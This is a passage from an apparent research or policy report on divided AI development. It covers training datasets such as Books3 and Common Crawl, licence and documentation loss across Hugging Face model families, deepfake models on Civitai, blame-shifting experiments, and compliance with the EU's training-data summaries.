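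Unlike LAION-5B, Books3 contained the works themselves. Companies had been using it for years before a Danish anti-piracy group got the main copy taken down in August 2023. That month, *The Atlantic* identified many of the authors whose books were in the dataset.

Dividing the work protected these companies poorly, if that was its purpose, since the judge in the Anthropic case held the company responsible for its own download of Books3. The lawsuit also revealed that Anthropic itself had downloaded more than seven million books from two other pirate libraries, over 35 times as many as Books3 contains. This is a rare public view of what a company did without an intermediary, whereas Books3 was described in a paper that anyone could read.

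### Common Crawl

Common Crawl, the American non-profit whose data LAION drew on, has been copying web pages since 2008. Far more developers depend on it than on LAION. Schuhmann and colleagues describe monthly releases of about three billion pages each. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had used a filtered version of Common Crawl's data.

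Common Crawl began more than a decade before ChatGPT, and AI companies did not set it up as a data supplier. Its founder's family trust provided almost all of its money for 15 years. In November 2025, *The Atlantic* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each donated $250,000 in 2023. It also reported that the archive held many paywalled articles and that Common Crawl had told publishers it was removing their material, although the files had not changed. Common Crawl denied misleading anyone and said that its crawler does not log in to websites or evade access restrictions.

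If the reporting is right, dividing the work weakened publishers' control. A newspaper that objects to training can block an AI company's crawler, but the company may still obtain the articles from an archive that captured them earlier. The newspaper then has to ask the non-profit that runs the archive to delete them, and that non-profit may now receive money from the companies that use it. The donations create a conflict of interest, but they cannot explain why Common Crawl began collecting the pages, and $250,000 is a small sum for either company.

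### What outsiders can see

Stanford could search LAION-5B because LAION had published it. Outsiders could not search the 400 million image-text pairs used to train OpenAI's CLIP or the 6.6 billion used to train Google's BASIC, because neither company had released its data. LAION's founders argued that companies collected their private datasets by much the same methods, which would make it likely that some contained similar images.

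Stability's models suggest that putting development and release under one company can reduce transparency. The documentation for versions 1 and 2 named LAION-5B and warned that it contained adult material. By the time of Stable Diffusion XL in 2023, Stability controlled both development and release. The judge noted that the documentation for these models no longer recorded how Stability had trained them or mentioned adult, violent or sexual content in the data. Getty's lawsuit, filed in January 2023, may have made the company more cautious. Meta made a similar change the same year, naming Books3 as a source for its first LLaMA model but describing the data for Llama 2 only in general terms.

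These cases became famous because something went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often divided development leads to harm. Thousands of public datasets have never drawn press coverage or a lawsuit. The cases also over-represent open data, since faults in secret datasets usually do not become public. Downstream companies can also be careful. Google decided not to release Imagen because of biases linked to its training data, and that decision received much less attention than the Stanford report.

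There is also no comparison group. To find out whether dividing the work made abuse images more likely to end up in a dataset, researchers would have to run the same checks on datasets that integrated firms built for themselves from similar web pages of the same period. The firms would have to agree to this, and in 2022 no law gave anyone the power to make them.

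## What studies of open model platforms show

Several research teams have collected public records in bulk, mostly from Hugging Face, to measure how organisations divide development and what happens to information as a model passes from one to the next. The records are licences, documentation and tags that name a model's parent or training data. Uploaders supplied nearly all of this voluntarily, and most of it dates from before August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. The studies therefore mainly show what organisations pass on when the law requires little of them.

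### Mapping the organisations

Cen and colleagues built their map of the AI industry from news articles, press releases and company blogs. They started with 36 large model developers, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral AI. For every month since November 2022, a program searched Google for each developer's name with words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing". It collected up to 15 results from each general search and up to five from each search of a particular news site. This produced more than 13,000 documents, and a language model extracted the relationships they described.

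The map includes roughly 9,700 organisations, of which 4,520 appear at least three times. The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand and found 45 correct in every respect and one with the wrong status. They could not check the other four, in some cases because the page no longer existed.

The extraction seems fairly accurate, so the greater weakness is the search's coverage. The search missed private deals, used English keywords and could not access paywalled pages. A small company that fine-tunes an open model for a local hospital appears only if the search for one of the 36 developers found a document that mentions it. A university group that publishes a dataset without a press release is also likely to be missing. The map therefore probably undercounts organisations like the dataset non-profit and the app company in the invented chain.

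The same bias affects the map's figures on concentration. The most connected tenth of companies account for about 80% of the links between companies, but the search was built around 36 large developers, so it was bound to find many links to them.

The map is more useful as evidence that even the largest developers divide their work. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all used Scale AI to prepare or label training data. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, so it is hard to say whether the two count as separate organisations. A firm that does everything itself is a useful benchmark for comparing laws, but real firms only approximate it.

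### Datasets with missing or wrong licences

A licence sets the conditions for using a dataset or model. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use, while others forbid commercial use or particular harmful uses. Where no law requires a dataset builder to tell others about its data, the licence may be the only binding instruction that comes with the data.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning. Academic organisations had helped create 69% of them. Its annotators looked for the licence each dataset's creators had chosen, then compared it with the labels on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three websites where developers find data. The websites showed no licence for 69–72% of the datasets. The annotators reduced that share to about 31% by reading the original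 papers and project pages.

The audit also found that the websites' labels were too permissive for 16–29% of the datasets. That range includes many cases where a website simply showed no licence. The detailed figures for Hugging Face separate blanks from wrong labels:

| What the authors allowed | Datasets | Labelled for commercial use | No licence shown | Labelled as restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
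| Commercial use | 856 | 176 | 677 | 3 |
| No licence found | 570 | 164 | 395 | 11 |
| Only non-commercial or academic use | 432 | 122 | 217 | 93 |

Hugging Face showed a restriction for only 93 of the 432 datasets whose authors had restricted their use. A company that relied on the platform's labels would have thought it could use 122 of the 432 commercially.

Mahari and colleagues found that people often mistook the licence on a project's code for the licence on its data, which suggests confusion more than intent. The audit's count of restricted datasets may also be too high, because it treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers to build competing models from its outputs, as a non-commercial licence. Those terms accounted for 12% of the licences recorded, and they may not bind someone who only downloads a dataset of such outputs. The sample also contains only fine-tuning data,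 so it provides little evidence about the web-scale collections that developers use for pre-training.

### Families of models

Hugging Face listed 3.27 million models on 23 November 2026, according to the paper *Spanner* (2026). Uploaders can tag a model with the name of its parent but don't have to. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a measurement that more than 60% of models name no parent, and describes the record of which models were fine-tuned from which as "almost entirely on the honor system". Some of these models have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch. Other basic facts are missing too. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that only 49.2% of about a million models had a tag for the task they perform.

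Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the available tags to build family trees from 1.86 million models. One family descends from Granite 3.1, a language model that IBM published, and contains 147 models in five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct children, five of them fine-tuned and 13 compressed to need less memory. Only two of the children, both fine-tuned, have descendants.

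Across all the families, three things tend to change between parent and child:

- **Licence.** In 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, or about 48,000, the child has a different licence. The changes mostly run from restrictive licences to less restrictive ones.
- **Length of documentation.** The child's model card, the page that describes a model, is on average about half as long as the parent's, a loss of roughly 5,000 characters.
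- **Authorship of documentation.** About 30% of derived models have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated".

Changing a model's licence can remove a safety condition. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses, such as generating pornography, and requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include the same terms. When developers release models derived directly from Gemma under a different licence, they most often choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such provisions. Someone who downloads one of these models may never learn that Google restricted the original.

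Not every change of licence is a breach. A company can put a new licence on its own model, and some licences let people choose different terms for modified versions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers value openness more than they fear legal enforcement, but this is a hypothesis, as they did not study developers' reasons. An uploader who drops the Gemma terms but still names a Gemma model as the parent has left the evidence visible, which looks more like carelessness than avoidance. Someone trying to hide a model's origin would leave the parent field blank, and the study would not count the pair.

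The halving of model card length is also difficult to interpret. A short card loses little if it links to a detailed one for the parent model, and the EU expects a fine-tuner to document mainly its own changes. It would be a serious problem if the short card left out a known danger that fine-tuning had made worse. The study measured length and searched for certain phrases, so its data cannot distinguish these cases. It also found that models outside any recorded family lack cards far more often than models within one, so having a recorded parent is associated with more documentation.

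Counting every model equally may exaggerate the problem, because people rarely use most of them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models derived at least twice from a base model received 7% of downloads. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the 1,000 most downloaded models had better documentation than the 1,000 least downloaded.

A popular model can be built on models from other developers. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) traces models published up to February 2026 and links NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B to an image model from Google and a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Even NVIDIA, one of the world's richest companies, would have to rely on Google and Alibaba for facts about how those models were trained.

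Researchers are trying to make records of which model descends from which less dependent on developers' honesty. The *modelDNA* tool compares samples of two models' weights to test whether one descends from the other, and it is designed to avoid false claims of descent, even at the risk of missing real ones. The method requires published weights, so it cannot identify the parent of a model that a company sells only as an online service.

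### From models to applications

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences further down the chain. They collected the records of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models up to April 2025, then searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for software that used any of 9,112 popular models. By analysing the code, they confirmed that 136,375 projects loaded one of these models and did not just mention its name.

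The researchers then checked whether the licence at each step was compatible with the one before it. The answer depended heavily on which rules of compatibility they used. They compared their own rules with those of the European Commission's licensing tool and those from an earlier study of AI models on GitHub:

| Link in the chain | Conflicts under their own rules | Under the Commission's rules | Under the earlier study's rules |
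|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to application | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

Most of the study's headline figure of 35.5% depends on one assumption. Many licences written for AI models restrict harmful uses, and Jewitt and colleagues read them as requiring an application to include the model's terms even if its own code has a different licence. Applications that replaced such a licence with a permissive one account for 85% of the conflicts at this step. Without them, the rate would be about 5%.

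That assumption is questionable because a program may contain only an instruction to download the model when someone runs it. Its programmer can reasonably put an MIT licence on the code without claiming that the licence covers the model. However, the Commission's rules were not designed for AI licences and miss their use restrictions, so 3.2% is probably too low. The headline figure is best read as the share of links where the application's licence omits the model's conditions, which does not necessarily mean that anyone broke the law.

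Developers could resolve 86% of the conflicts at this step by choosing another licence for their software. Since the fix is so simple, many developers probably never considered whether the licences were compatible. Jewitt and colleagues likewise blame convenience, limited knowledge of licences and platforms' default settings, though their data do not include developers' reasons.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, shows how seldom outsiders can trace a model from its data to its use. Of the 1.92 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, only 7.1% named a training dataset and 29.6% named a parent model. About one in 290 models, or 6,664, had a traceable dataset, met the study's minimum for popularity and had at least one application on GitHub. These models formed 124,278 chains with their datasets and applications.

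Permissive licences require the full licence text and a notice naming the copyright holder. The follow-up also found that, among works with permissive labels, 2.3% of datasets, 3.2% of models and 74.2% of applications included both.

The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which helps programs compare the meaning of sentences, illustrates what gets lost at each step:

1. **From data to model.** The model or one of its ancestors names at least one training dataset, since the study excluded chains without one. The tag contains the dataset's name but does not explain how its builder collected or filtered it.
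2. **At the model.** The uploader labelled the model Apache 2.0 but did not include the full text of the licence.
3. **From model to application.** The study found 907 applications that use the model. Their developers cannot pass on a licence text that never came with it.

The missing text does little practical harm here, because anyone can find the standard Apache licence online. A missing record of how the training data was filtered is much harder to replace. For example, an app developer who wanted to know whether all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was trained on private messages would have to go back through each step and hope that the dataset's builder had recorded the answer.

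Some information also disappears during the handover itself. Among models with a complete licence and copyright notice, only 121 of 2,104 links to applications (5.75%) preserved the notice. Among datasets with complete documents, 16 of 58 links to models did. The dataset sample is small, and the test detected only the exact wording of the notice, so it would have missed a developer who credited the source in different words.

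If a dataset builder never recorded a piece of information, an integrated firm with the same habits would lack it too. Dividing the work is a more plausible cause of the gap when the builder recorded the information and the next organisation left it out. Most of the missing licence texts in this audit are gaps of the first kind, because they were absent from the original upload.

### Downloadable deepfake models

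Licence studies cannot show whether losing licence conditions leads to harm. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) came closer by counting image models that people had adapted to depict identifiable individuals. It found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a platform for sharing image models. Users downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

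The researchers also labelled 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged about 2,080 of these to be deepfake models, and 96% of those depicted women. Many of the subjects were actors or musicians, but some were social media users, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. None of the model cards included a statement that the person depicted had consented. Tags and descriptions suggested that uploaders intended many of the models for sexual images.

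Responsibility depended partly on the platform:

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on real people | Banned content published without the explicit consent of the people represented | Banned sexual or suggestive depictions on the site, but did not explicitly ban models of real people without consent |
| Route to removal | Users could report a model | People could ask for the removal of their likeness |
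| Deepfake models in the sample | 197 of 5,158 (4%) | 1,884 of 10,191 (18%) |

An uploader on Civitai could therefore follow the wording of the rules by keeping the preview images harmless, whatever the model could generate once downloaded. Hawkins and colleagues say in their summary that the models violate the platforms' terms of service, but their comparison of the rules supports this clearly only for Hugging Face.

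The difference between the platforms does not prove that the stricter rule worked. The Civitai sample included only the type of variant that the researchers had already found to be most common among deepfakes, which raises Civitai's percentage. Civitai also attracts people who want to make images, while Hugging Face hosts models of every kind.

Both platforms mostly seemed to wait for complaints, though Civitai could act earlier when it chose to. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child abuse images, and the researchers found no models on the site designed to depict real children realistically. They also found that a few people had uploaded a large share of the models. One of the 2,804 people who uploaded "Celebrity" models had published 975, so banning the most active accounts might remove many models quickly.

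The developers of Stable Diffusion and Flux had no direct control over what people did with the downloaded weights. The EU's one-third rule would almost certainly not cover the people who uploaded adaptations, because such small adaptations take very little compute. Hacker and Holweg's proposed risk test might cover them.

The study counted models and downloads, so it does not measure how many images were made or how many people were victims. One person may download the same model several times, and another may use it to create thousands of images. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, and they inferred each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. The study also cannot show whether the problem was caused by dividing the work or by publishing the weights. Hawkins and colleagues note that filters often make deepfakes harder to produce with closed models, but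 a firm that did all the development itself would also lose that control if it published its weights.

### The missing comparison with integrated firms

None of these studies compares divided chains with integrated firms. An integrated firm that sells access to its own model need not publish the licence, parent model or dataset that researchers count in these studies. A platform study would not detect whether the firm's internal records are excellent or almost non-existent.

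The closest thing to a comparison comes from the 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues, part of which covered 15 prominent organisations on Hugging Face, including Google, Microsoft and Intel. Of their 462 permissively labelled datasets and models, only seven (1.5%) had both a full licence text and a copyright notice. That rate is no better than the average for all uploaders, even though many of these organisations have lawyers and each controls its own uploads.

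The design of the platform may explain more than the number of organisations involved. GitHub encourages programmers to add a licence file, while Hugging Face lets uploaders pick a licence from a list and displays it as a label. This alone could account for the large difference between applications and models in the audit.

Researchers could run a better test with existing data. Laufer and colleagues published their dataset, and every model's name includes the account that uploaded it, so researchers could separate the parent–child pairs made by one organisation from those in which a different organisation made the child. If model cards shrink just as much when IBM adapts its own Granite model as when another organisation does, dividing the work is probably not the cause. If they shrink much more when another organisation adapts the model, that would be the first large-scale evidence that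 documentation gets worse when a model passes from one organisation to another.

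## Experiments and interviews on shared responsibility

Records on model platforms rarely explain why a developer left information out. People may feel less responsible, or expect less blame, when somebody else contributes to the outcome. Economists have tested this idea in laboratory games, and other researchers have interviewed AI engineers about their responsibilities.

### Handing over an unpleasant decision

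*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which participants, called principals, repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient. Principals could decide themselves or hire an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, attribute this result to diffused responsibility, in which the principal feels less responsible and the agent feels they are following orders. Their own experiment tested whether other people also blame the principal less. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A could divide 20 points equally, or choose an unfair division that gave nine points each to A and player B and one point each to two recipients. A could also make B decide. A point was worth 3 Swiss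 francs, or about $2.40, so the unfair division earned A almost $10 more than the equal one.

In some sessions, one recipient could spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players. The table gives the average penalties when the division was unfair, including those in two variants of the game.

| Who chose the unfair division | Penalty for A | Penalty for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.27 | 0.75 |
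| B, after A delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after A delegated to it | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| B, when A could only delegate or be fair | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Delegating to B cut A's penalty by about 70% and was A's most profitable option, with an expected 5.93 points, against 4.80 for dividing equally and 4.73 for dividing unfairly. The share of A players who delegated was 17% when recipients could not punish anyone and 56% when they could. The sessions were otherwise the same, so the increase is good evidence that people delegate to avoid blame. In a version with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second.

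However, in the sessions with punishment, the division was unfair about as often when A could delegate (39% of groups) as when A could not (38%). The agents in the earlier experiments may have been less generous because they wanted principals to hire them again, whereas B had no such reason to please A.

Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a measure of responsibility based on how much each player's action raised the probability of an unfair result. Let q be the probability that observers expect before anyone acts, and β the probability that B will be unfair if A delegates. If β is greater than q, and B does choose the unfair division, A's share of the responsibility is

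(β − q) / (1 − q)

Suppose observers expect 20% of A players to choose unfairly themselves and 50% to delegate. If 40% of B players choose unfairly, the probability of an unfair outcome, q, is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.4. Delegating does not raise this probability, so B carries all the responsibility. If 80% of B players choose unfairly, q is 0.6, and A and B share the responsibility equally. This measure explained 42% of the variation in penalties, more than measures based only on the outcome (21%) or on intentions (29%).

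By the same reasoning, a company that buys data from a supplier known to ignore websites' opt-outs should get more of the blame than one whose supplier had a good record. But people can be lenient towards the first party even when it leaves the second with little choice. In an experiment by Coffman that Bartling and Fischbacher describe, observers punished players less for taking money through an intermediary than for taking it directly, even if the intermediary had nothing left to share. A company that pays a data contractor too little to check its work might escape some blame in the same way.

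In these games, A had no ordinary reason to delegate, because B had no special skill and did not work more cheaply. The experiments therefore show that avoiding blame can be reason enough to delegate. But an AI company often buys a model because it could not afford to train one, and the experiments don't show how much avoiding blame matters when delegating also saves money. The recipients also knew exactly who had made the decision, which a rejected job applicant seldom does. Finally, the law can assign responsibility differently from public opinion. The EU's rule on commissioned models, for example, holds the customer responsible instead of the contractor.

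### How engineers describe their part

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who work on AI, including four university researchers, seven contributors to open-source projects and employees of eight companies. Many acknowledged that AI systems could cause harm but thought that preventing it was the job of somebody else, usually outside their own team.

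A researcher who developed a general method for improving models was not worried about misuse beyond the ways anyone can abuse machine learning. Another participant compared the work to making machinery for pipes that a customer then turns into gun barrels, and did not know how to prevent harm "because I didn't make the gun".

An engineer who built translation demonstrations from existing parts did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework. When asked about biased translations, the engineer expected the next specialist to understand the problem and placed final responsibility on the client who deployed the service. Working closer to the customer did not always make people feel more responsible, however. A technical lead at a company selling virtual-reality services to defence clients welcomed having programme managers between the engineers and the users.

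In their stakeholder analysis, Hopkins and colleagues warn of a "nobody's fault" environment in which each organisation can plausibly blame another. The translation engineer in Widder and Nafus's study seemed to be stating a fact about how software works rather than deflecting blame, and even apologised for having so little to say about ethics. If that is typical, a safety check can be missing without anyone having tried to avoid a duty.

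Some participants did take responsibility. A client asked one engineer's team to track the movements of garment workers. She watched the client's videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would report them for taking breaks. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. She could object because she had looked at the training data, which an engineer who receives only a finished model cannot see.

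Contact with customers also matters. One participant knew all his current clients but expected to lose track of them once his company released its software publicly. Another preferred to distribute a framework to people who registered an email address, so that the company could stay in touch with them. A university lab that publishes open weights has no list of its users, so if it discovers a dangerous fault, it cannot write to every company that uses the model.

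Nearly half the participants mentioned privacy laws or similar rules in their industry or company. Widder and Nafus argue that such rules give engineers a common language and let outsiders hold companies to account. This is some evidence that a clearly assigned legal duty would get attention that a general ethics guideline does not.

The interviews show how engineers reason, but not whether their products were less safe than those of integrated firms. Some of the obstacles also arose inside a single company. One employee had no working time set aside for responsible AI, and a researcher who talked to customers saw engineers fill in the ethics assessments in the researcher's place.

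### What developers ask for and what they get

Developers who build on other people's models mostly ask how to make them work. *From Release to Adoption* (2025) examined problems that developers reported when reusing pre-trained models, and classed 115 of them as information or documentation problems. Of these, 61 were requests for instructions, 26 concerned missing, unclear or incorrect documentation, and 18 were requests for further resources, such as the original training settings, training scripts or a list of supported models. Safety tests and the origin of the training data were not among the common requests for further resources.

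*When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, also found that developers often struggled to load and run models and wanted practical guidance. This suggests that uploaders face little public pressure to explain how they tested a model or chose its data. But public discussions over-represent technical faults, because a developer whose program crashes will post a question, while a company's lawyer worried about copyright is more likely to write to the supplier privately.

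*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed both the people who publish models on Hugging Face and those who use them. Only 22% of the publishers said that they completely documented more than 80% of their models. Their reasons were mostly mundane:

| Reason for incomplete documentation | Share of publishers |
|---|---|
| Time pressure | 65.7% |
| Technical complexity | 40.0% |
| Fear of helping competitors | 13.2% |
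| Proprietary information, such as details of the base model | 10.5% |

These answers suggest neglect more than concealment, although some people may not admit to hiding information, and the most secretive companies are unlikely to publish their models on Hugging Face at all. Time pressure may be partly a result of dividing the work. Someone who documents a model for outsiders spends time that only the outsiders get back, whereas a firm that documents it for another of its own teams gets the benefit.

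Some information exists but never reaches the people who need it. For 16 of 20 types of information, publishers and users gave significantly different answers about where it should be. Users who cannot find what they need test the model themselves, ask other users or choose a different model.

### Explanations that pass through several firms

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares what one organisation with access to all of an AI system could find out with what several organisations could piece together about the same system. Platform records do not allow this comparison.

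Their example is a hiring tool built from several firms' services, whose seller must explain each decision. A common kind of explanation estimates how a small change in each input would alter the applicant's score. To produce one, a developer makes hundreds or thousands of slight changes to the input and observes the results. An integrated firm can do this for the whole system. A firm at the end of a supply chain may be able to do it only for its own component, and then has to combine the result with explanations from its suppliers.

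Suppose an extra year of experience adds two points to a supplier's score, and each of those points adds three to the final score. The extra year then adds six points to the final score. If both firms overestimate their part by 10%, the combined estimate is 2.2 × 3.3, or 7.26 points, which is 21% too high. With four firms, the same error at each step would make the estimate 46% too high. In practice, some errors would cancel out.

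Hopkins and colleagues proved an upper limit for chains in which each firm supplies the next. Let d be the number of firms and e the expected squared error in the first firm's explanation. Under their assumptions, the expected squared error at the end is at most

a^(d−1) × e + b × (1 + a + … + a^(d−2))

The constants a and b depend on the models and on how accurately each firm estimates its own part. If a is 2 and both b and e are 1, the limit is 3 for two firms and 15 for four.

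They then tested this on small neural networks trained on artificial data, in 50 trials of 100 cases each. The combined explanations differed more from the direct ones as the chain grew longer and as each firm relied on more suppliers. The researchers also calculated that a rejected applicant would have to change more to reverse the decision by following the combined explanation than by following the direct one.

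The networks were far simpler than a commercial hiring tool, so the errors in real products could be larger or smaller. The problem also depends on limited access. A firm at the end of the chain could produce a direct explanation if it queried its suppliers' models often enough, but Hopkins and colleagues assume that this would cost too much. If the models' weights are open, the firm can run the queries on its own computers. The risk is greatest where suppliers keep their models secret and charge for every use.

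This matters for duties to explain rejections, such as Colorado's. Everyone in the chain could supply an explanation on time, and the applicant could still try to improve the wrong thing.

### What fine-tuning keeps and undoes

Hopkins and colleagues also studied how an upstream developer's choices limit what a fine-tuner can achieve. They trained image models to tell water birds from land birds. Water birds appear mostly against water, so a model can learn to judge by the background. The researchers treated the background as a sensitive attribute, like sex or race in hiring, and penalised models that classified birds differently because of it. Training minimised

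prediction error + α × unfairness

where a larger α put more weight on fairness. They varied α and the definition of fairness for both the original and the fine-tuned models, and trained more than 10,000 models in all.

Fine-tuning could undo the original model's fairness, but the original developer's choices still affected the fine-tuned models. The more weight the original developer had put on fairness, the more accuracy a fine-tuner had to give up to reach a given level of fairness. The original developer's choice of fairness definition also mattered more than the fine-tuner's.

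One reason may be that the researchers fine-tuned only the final layer of each model. A company that retrained every layer would have more freedom to change the model, though at greater cost. An integrated firm could also retrain the original model with a different goal. The fine-tuning company in the invented chain would have to persuade the university lab to do that, or find another model.

Hopkins and colleagues point out that a developer may also miss links between its suppliers. For example, the fine-tuning company's employment records might overlap with the web pages the lab used for training. The model could then be overconfident about cases it had effectively seen twice, and the company would not know to check for this. An integrated firm would have both datasets and could compare them.

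Ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a language model's safeguards, so the original developer's safety test results may not apply to the adapted model. If the fine-tuner stays below the EU's one-third threshold, it has no duty as a model provider to repeat the tests. An integrated firm's models can change in the same way, but the firm has the original tests and can rerun them.

### Measuring bias across several vendors

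Hiring tools often combine parts from different vendors, such as a parser that extracts information from CVs and a program that ranks candidates. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research and laws on these tools and argues that parts which each seem fair can discriminate when combined.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. American employment law uses a four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job:

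| Stage | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV parser | 900 of 1,000 | 770 of 1,000 | 86% |
| Ranking program | 450 of 900 | 331 of 770 | 86% |
| Both together | 450 of 1,000 | 331 of 1,000 | 74% |

Each vendor could truthfully report that its product meets the rule even though the combined tool does not. Vendors may also define fairness differently, for example as equal selection rates or equal error rates, and a tool often cannot satisfy both.

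Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and claim that nobody could see enough to audit the whole system, even if every party cooperated. That seems too strong, because an employer that knows the sex of its applicants can calculate the 74% figure without seeing any vendor's code, and cooperating vendors could test their products together. The claim is more persuasive when the parties don't cooperate, since a job platform may hold the applicant data and have no duty to share it.

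Finding the cause is harder than detecting the problem. In the example, the two vendors contribute almost equally, so each can blame the other. A real tool also includes the employer's cut-off score, and any part of the tool may have changed since the last audit. Even when the parties identify the cause, the employer may be legally responsible for a model that only the vendor can change.

New York City's Local Law 144 offers some evidence of what happens when only one party has the duty. It requires employers to commission annual bias audits of automated hiring tools and publish summaries, but places no duties on vendors, which can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. Some of the others may have been outside the law's scope or ignored a duty they could have met, so the figure doesn't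 show how often reports were missing because vendors withheld information.

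## What companies have disclosed since the duties began

The EU's training-data summary is the most direct test of whether providers perform their duties, because anyone can check whether a provider has published one. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models mostly meet their other obligations through internal and confidential documents. Outsiders therefore cannot count how many providers have prepared technical documentation, or how many have given downstream firms enough information.

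Providers have had to publish a summary for every new general-purpose model since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce this until 2 August 2026. Models already on the EU market before the duty began have until 2 August 2027. A model released in June 2025 that still has no summary is therefore within the rules. If a model released in September 2025 still has none, its provider has been in breach since the release, although the AI Office could not have fined it for the first eleven months.

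### From five summaries to eighty

Blankvoort and Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz, of Mozilla, had found only five training-data summaries by 12 January 2026, after what they describe as an exhaustive search. Many major developers had released updated models by then, but none had published a summary. Hugging Face was an early exception among better-known companies, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

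The number of public summaries rose as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count on 7 August, five days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries. It also includes 46 models that the lab believes should have a summary but don't.

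Chinese developers changed the most. In early August the lab found a summary from only one, MiniMax. The later list has eight summaries, from MiniMax, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. The timing suggests that some companies waited until they could face fines, though part of the overall rise comes from new models and the lab's better searching.

The lab looked mainly at models it had heard of and does not estimate how many models need a summary in total, so 80 out of 126, or 63%, should not be read as the compliance rate.

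### Who published and who did not

The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. It does not sort developers by type, but its entries can be grouped by the provider's name:

| Developers | Summaries found | Models listed as missing one | Transparency grades | Usefulness grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, research and community projects (Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France, SpeakLeash, Poland's digital ministry) | 7 | 0 | B+ to A | C+ to A+ |
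| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 18 | 24 | C to C+ | D+ to C |
| Microsoft | 20 | 1 | D to C+ | F to C |
| ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent | 8 | 0 | D+ to C+ | D to C |
| IBM, Writer, Almawave and ServiceNow | 0 | 10 | None | None |
| All others | 27 | 11 | D to A+ | D+ to A+ |

The grades cover 64 summaries, because the lab is still evaluating the other 16.

More than half of the missing summaries belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train their own models and sell access to them under their own names. They are about as close as real companies get to the integrated firm in the earlier comparisons, and there is little doubt about who the provider is. If the lab is right about these models, a single rich company may fail to perform even a clear duty, so a missing summary further down a divided chain is weak evidence that the division caused the omission.

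Public and research projects got the best grades for their summaries. Apertus, the closest counterpart to the university lab in the invented chain, got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. But small companies can do as well. Pleias, a French start-up, got the top grade on both measures for one of its summaries. The comparison also favours universities, because one that quietly released a model without a summary would probably go unnoticed and so ungraded.

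Publishing a model's weights does not seem to predict a good summary. Among open-weight models, Apertus has a transparency grade of A, DeepSeek-V4 has a D+ and Microsoft's Phi-4 has a D. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, also open-weight, is listed as having no summary.

Companies that adapt other developers' models are the hardest group to assess, because the lab does not mark which models are modifications. Judging by its name, Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 is probably an adaptation of DeepSeek's R1. Microsoft has published a summary for it, but the list does not show how much compute Microsoft added, so it is unclear whether the one-third rule required the summary.

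Neither list includes Cursor or Moonshot, the companies behind Composer 2, although Cursor may well count as that model's provider. The lab may not have examined Composer 2. A proper count of modifiers would have to start from the models that pass the one-third threshold, which requires compute figures for both the original training and the modification.

### What the summaries leave out

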